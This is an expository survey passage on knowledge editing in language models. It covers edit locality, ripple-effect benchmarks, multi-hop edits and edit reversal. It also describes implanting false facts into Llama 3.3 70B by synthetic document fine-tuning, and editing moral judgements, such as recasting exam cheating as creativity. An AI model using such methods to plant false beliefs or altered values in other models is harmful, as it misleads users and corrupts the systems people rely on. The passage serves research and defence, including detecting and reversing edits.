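An average over more measures can hide even more of the differences between methods. Jeong and colleagues average success, generalisation, locality and general abilities. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method with repeated passes, averaged 49.9 and AlphaEdit 45.3. Yet AlphaEdit was better at both generalisation (59.4% against 55.8%) and locality (15.8% against 1.9%). LocFT-BF's higher average came from its success rate and the model's general abilities.

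A single pair of generalisation and locality scores can also mislead, because it reflects one choice of settings. At α = 0.85, KLOD has much better locality than LocFT-BF but generalises less well, so neither is clearly better. At α = 1.0, KLOD beats LocFT-BF on both, with 62.4% generalisation and 19.5% locality. Plotting generalisation against locality over a range of settings, as Yang and colleagues did for image classifiers, shows how the comparison changes.

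When measuring a full curve takes too much computation, researchers can match the methods on one aim and compare them on the other. To test whether KLOD's advantage came only from stopping early, Jeong and colleagues compared it with ordinary training loss cut off at a threshold, adjusted to generalise about equally well (46.2% against 47.4%). KLOD's locality was still higher, at 44.8% against 37.5%.

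Even a curve of generalisation against locality reflects only the inputs tested. ROME would look close to ideal on a plot of results for paraphrases against results for neighbouring subjects, because neither axis measures the damage it does to other facts about the edited subject.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

A change to one matrix for one fact has the form r gᵀ, where r is the residual and g is a row of adjustable numbers. Another key k′ receives the fraction g · k′. In the 2×2 example, an ideal edit would satisfy three conditions:

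- g · (1, 1) = 1, for the edited key
- g · (1, 0.9) = 1, for the paraphrase
- g · (1, 0) = 0, for the neighbour

Meeting the first two conditions requires g = (1, 0), which gives the neighbour the whole change. Meeting the first and third requires g = (0, 1), which gives the paraphrase 0.9 of the change. With only two numbers to choose, no edit can meet all three conditions.

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so an editor who knew a few hundred relevant keys could usually satisfy every condition exactly. But if some of these keys were very similar, g would have to be very long, and it would disturb other inputs. Once the keys to protect span every direction, no edit can leave all their outputs unchanged.

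*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents the conflict between generalisation and locality as an impossibility theorem. It attributes the conflict to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The paper concludes that no engineering technique can preserve both beyond a certain number of edits, but it doesn't claim that editing is useless. Perfect locality is also stricter than most users need, since small shifts in a layer's output often leave the model's answer unchanged.

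Present methods are still far from any such limit. KLOD and LocFT-BF edit the same down-projection matrix in the same layer, so the keys entering it are identical. The large difference in their locality on Llama must therefore come from the training objective. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD raised both generalisation, from 55.2% to 68.1%, and locality, from 8.1% to 29.5%. Jeong and colleagues still call the trade-off inherent, and even with KLOD, 3,000 edits changed most of the tested behaviour on unrelated CounterFact prompts.

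Another option is to change the keys. Yan and colleagues added a small trained component that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards the edited key, with a gate that leaves other keys alone. On wordings it had not been trained on, the component raised ROME's success from 62.6% to 75.5% but lowered locality from 96.1% to 94.6%. This supports the view that poorly placed keys cause many failures to generalise. However, the component needs its own training, and the tests covered only one edit at a time.

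Questions about the same subject are harder to separate because their keys at the end of the subject's name are nearly identical, whatever the update rule. Editing at a later token, after the model has processed the question, could help separate them, but such edits in GPT-2 XL generalised poorly or affected other subjects. The remaining option is to choose a better target value. Zhang and colleagues tried this by making the edited model's internal states resemble those of an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, the share of same-subject questions on which the correct answer stayed ahead rose from 6.8% to 28.4%, still far below the unedited model's 80.4%. However, the paraphrase score fell from 99.3% to 96.3%.

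## What else changes when one fact is edited

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the tower must also be in France, and the mayor of its city must be the mayor of Paris. Researchers built two test sets in 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, to check whether edited models draw these conclusions. Tests that use only paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects don't measure this.

### RippleEdits

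In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits, each with roughly 19 to 27 questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited one. Half of the edits insert facts recently added to Wikidata. The other half pair a random or popular subject with a false object.

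One example edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The table shows what should follow from this edit under each of the six criteria, and the average percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after editing. Cohen and colleagues don't report this average for two of the criteria.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
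| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too | – | – | – |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – | – |
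| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The question about the Space Needle's country falls under logical generalisation, because anything in Paris is also in France. Only aliasing worked reliably, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting.

Cohen and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so the low scores for relation specificity reflect facts that the model lost. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL lost more than 60% of the other facts they tested about the same subject. Questions about one subject have nearly identical keys, which would explain the loss.

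Popular subjects, which have many more related facts, were harder. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for random ones. A famous landmark such as the Space Needle is closer to the popular group.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that" and before the question, worked much better than editing the weights. For LLaMA-7B and random subjects, the prompt averaged 82.5% across the criteria and ROME averaged 48.7%. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA by type, and most involved a new error. The model said something like "unknown" in 45% of them and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. It kept its old answer in the other 20.5%.

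### Scores from 2026

More recent editors have the same difficulty. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on RippleEdits with GPT-J. They measured the share of implied facts that the edited model updates correctly, and the share of facts that should stay the same but whose answers go from right to wrong. Of the five editors, GLAME uses a knowledge graph to spread an edit to related facts, and PMET is a close relative of MEMIT.

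| Method | Implied facts updated (%) | Facts to be kept but lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

On average, the edits wrongly changed answers about as often as they correctly updated implied ones. Models lost more facts when the keys for those facts were close to the edited key. Results for implied facts were better when the keys were moderately close, but could be worse when the keys were very close and the facts needed different answers. These are correlations, as Huang and colleagues point out, but they agree with the carry-over ratio.

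Their remedy is to plan all the changes together. The method first generates the implied facts with logical rules and collects facts to keep. It then searches for a target vector for the edit and for each implied fact, penalizing very different targets for similar keys and large changes near the keys of facts to keep. If too many targets fail to produce their answers, the method makes no edit. Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7% in both spread and preservation. The editor still has to find the consequences and insert them, because the model doesn't work them out itself.

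*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports much lower scores for weight edits in tests that used free generation and the same subjects for every method. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME scored 0.145 and AlphaEdit 0.168, while retrieving the stored fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.438. Retrieval also scored highest on GPT-J, at 0.396.

Park and Jo point out that any such comparison needs caution because RippleEdits scores cover only edits that pass an initial check. In their runs of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the model and method, so the averages came from different sets of facts.

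### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of reasoning. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. To answer, the model has to combine the edited fact with another one, which takes two steps, or "hops".

The main set has 9,218 chains of two to four facts, each with one to four false edits. Another 1,868 chains use real changes between 2021 and 2023. Each chain has three wordings of its question, and it counts as correct if the model answers at least one of them correctly. The researchers kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall individually, so a wrong answer is unlikely to result from the model lacking one of the original facts.

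The table gives results for GPT-J, a 2021 model, on 3,000 of the chains. The score counts old answers before editing and new answers afterwards. In the last column, the prompt led the model to write out its reasoning.

| Method | Edited facts recalled (%) | Multi-hop questions (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
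| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The gap was even wider for real changes, where ROME-edited models recalled every new fact but correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions, or 11.3% with written reasoning. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected the set of 3,000 because some of its edits conflicted with facts needed to answer other questions.

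They also proposed MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and stores the edits as sentences:

1. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and answers the first from its own knowledge.
2. A search finds the stored edit closest to that smaller question.
3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer and, if so, replaces the answer.
4. It then goes on to the next smaller question.

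GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly with MeLLo, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written reasoning. When the edits for all 3,000 chains were present at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2% and MEMIT's to 5.4%. With the stronger GPT-3.5, MeLLo scored 30.9% in the same test.

### Why early edits miss later steps

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for these failures. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. GPT-J then answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

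The second question never mentions Spain. To see when the model arrives at the missing name, the researchers converted the state at the last token into word probabilities after each layer. In two-step questions, the intermediate subject (such as "Spain") was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the intermediate subject from the state in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely, while removing an unrelated word did not.

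A similar test on MLP outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21. That test is weaker because it measured the answer's probability in the altered output rather than in the model's final prediction.

GPT-J identifies the country as Spain only after layers 3 to 8, which editing methods usually change. It then appears to retrieve the capital from deeper layers, which the edit did not change. This would also explain why written reasoning helps, since it puts the word "Spain" into the text for the early layers to process.

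If the explanation is right, the position of the edited fact in the chain should matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET:

| Edited fact | Example of a question | Old answer before the edit (%) | New answer after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain? | 50.6 | 64.3 |
| Second step | What is the capital of the country where Barcelona is located? | 41.7 | 2.9 |

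IFMET addresses this problem by editing each fact twice. The first edit uses an ordinary prompt and changes layers 3 to 8. The second uses a two-step prompt, such as the one about Barcelona, and changes layers 16 to 20 at the last token of the prompt. The next table shows the results in GPT-J when parts of the method are removed.

| Edit | Multi-hop questions (%) | Edited fact (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Locality (%) |
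|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, early layers only | 15.9 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 69.9 |
| Second edit with an ordinary prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 77.7 |
| Second edit in early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 86.9 | 70.3 |
| Second edit alone | 23.1 | 66.6 | 41.5 | 62.6 |

The improvement requires both the two-step prompt and the deeper layers. The same prompt failed in the early layers, which supports choosing where to edit by studying how the model recalls facts. Using both also lowers locality by almost nine points.

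On the full set of 3,000 questions with written reasoning, IFMET raised accuracy from 17.0% to 31.0%. The gain was largest when the edited facts came at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 11.9% to 35.2%. Part of the gain may come from the two-step prompts using the same kinds of relations as the test questions. The method also needs an additional fact for every edit, which Zhang and colleagues took from Wikidata. When LLaMA-2-7B supplied these facts instead, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 26.9% compared with 28.4%.

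### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

Ripple tests check conclusions one or two steps away from the edited fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) went further and tested what they call belief depth, meaning whether a model uses an implanted fact in practical tasks and keeps to it when challenged.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. A description of several paragraphs set out a world in which each fact was true. The study compared three methods:

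- Prompting used the most effective of 20 system prompts written by Claude.
- AlphaEdit inserted the description as a series of single-sentence facts.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the description, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact was true, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. They also trained probes on true and false statements, then applied the probes to the implanted facts.

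Prompted models used the new fact in the tasks but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without producing consistent answers, and adding more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help. Models trained on documents used most of the facts in distant tasks and defended them in debate, but obvious falsehoods were implanted less firmly. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

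A stricter probe, which looked for any direction separating implanted falsehoods from truths, still detected most of the implanted facts. It missed only the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short statements with a clear subject and object. Slocum and colleagues found that sentences that were too short lost their connection with one another, while longer ones gave noisier internal states to edit. But their tests of document training suggest that varied text itself matters. Training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

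Documents also cost more. The 40,000 documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Without the web texts and a marker at the start of each document, the model mentioned the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

### Damage to the structure of related facts

An edit can also disturb facts that it doesn't imply. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens by training small transformers on an artificial world in which the researchers knew every fact.

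The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three different circular orders. In each order, eight relations connect each entity to its neighbours up to four places away in either direction. If entity 2 follows entity 1 and entity 3 follows entity 2, entity 3 is two places after entity 1. The model learned from random walks along these relations, and its internal states for the entities formed rings that matched the circles.

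The researchers then used ROME to change a single neighbour. This distorted the ring and sometimes destroyed it, which they call representation shattering. The model also became worse at recalling other facts and at combining them. The distortion was greater when the new neighbour was further from the old one. In terms of weekdays, making Friday follow Monday moves the answer three places from Tuesday, while making Wednesday follow Monday moves it only one.

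Some distortion is unavoidable, because changing one link in a ring contradicts the others unless they change too. But this doesn't explain the loss of unrelated facts. Nishi and colleagues propose that the model relies on the shape of the ring to infer facts, so damage to the shape affects many answers at once. They found similar distortions for days of the week in Llama and Mamba models, and early signs of the same effect for countries and their cities. Their hypothesis is best supported in the artificial world, where the correct shape is known.

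### Whether the old fact is gone

A model edited to answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" may still contain the old fact. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning in the multi-hop tests, it gave the old answer to 42.8% of the questions before editing and to 29.4% after PMET edits.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that someone with only the edited weights can often identify the new answer and restore the old one. They used ROME to make single edits in four models. They then gave the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained the unedited weights in one layer so that the model would output the new answer stored in each edited matrix. After training on 600 examples, the model gave the correct answer for 99.4% of new edits in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was nearly as high for relations absent from the training examples.

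To undo an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

W_new = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a column times a row, like ROME's change, and the numbers σ decrease from left to right. If ROME's change is large compared with the rest of the matrix, it will closely match one of the first terms, and deleting those terms will remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the first term and of ROME's change had a cosine similarity of up to 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

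The table shows the results with 15 terms deleted. A restored answer is one that matches the unedited model's next token.

| Model | Old answer restored (%) | New answer remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 24.5 |

ROME adds a change to the old matrix, so subtracting exactly that change restores the old answer. Youssef and colleagues found that an approximate subtraction also works, without the original weights or any knowledge of the edited fact. They present this as a defence against people who use editing to plant misinformation. It also means that private data removed with such an edit may be recoverable. The experiment doesn't show which weights hold the old answer, because the edit left the rest of the network unchanged.

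### Moral judgements

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applies the same method to moral judgements, replacing subject, relation and object with an action, a verb and a judgement. For example, one edit changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". GPT-4 generated more than 1,200 such edits, based on four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism.

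The table gives average scores, with 1 the best possible, for GPT-2 XL on the 1,200 more specific actions. LoRA trains small matrices added to the frozen model, and IKE puts examples of the edit into the prompt.

| Method | Edited judgement | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
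| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME nearly always produced the new judgement for the original wording, but usually failed when the action was described differently. Ripa and Davies attribute this to ROME's use of the action as the subject. "Bending the rules during an exam" has a different key from "cheating on an exam", so the edit may affect it much less. They also suggest that models may store moral reasoning less locally than facts. The scores could be explained without that difference, since ROME also has trouble with reworded names in factual edits.

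All five methods appeared to leave unrelated judgements almost unchanged, with average shifts in probability below 0.003. Ripa and Davies consider this measure limited. The probability of a very unlikely word can change severalfold and still shift by less than 0.003. The benchmark also tests only which word completes a sentence. A model that completes "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" might still advise a student against cheating.
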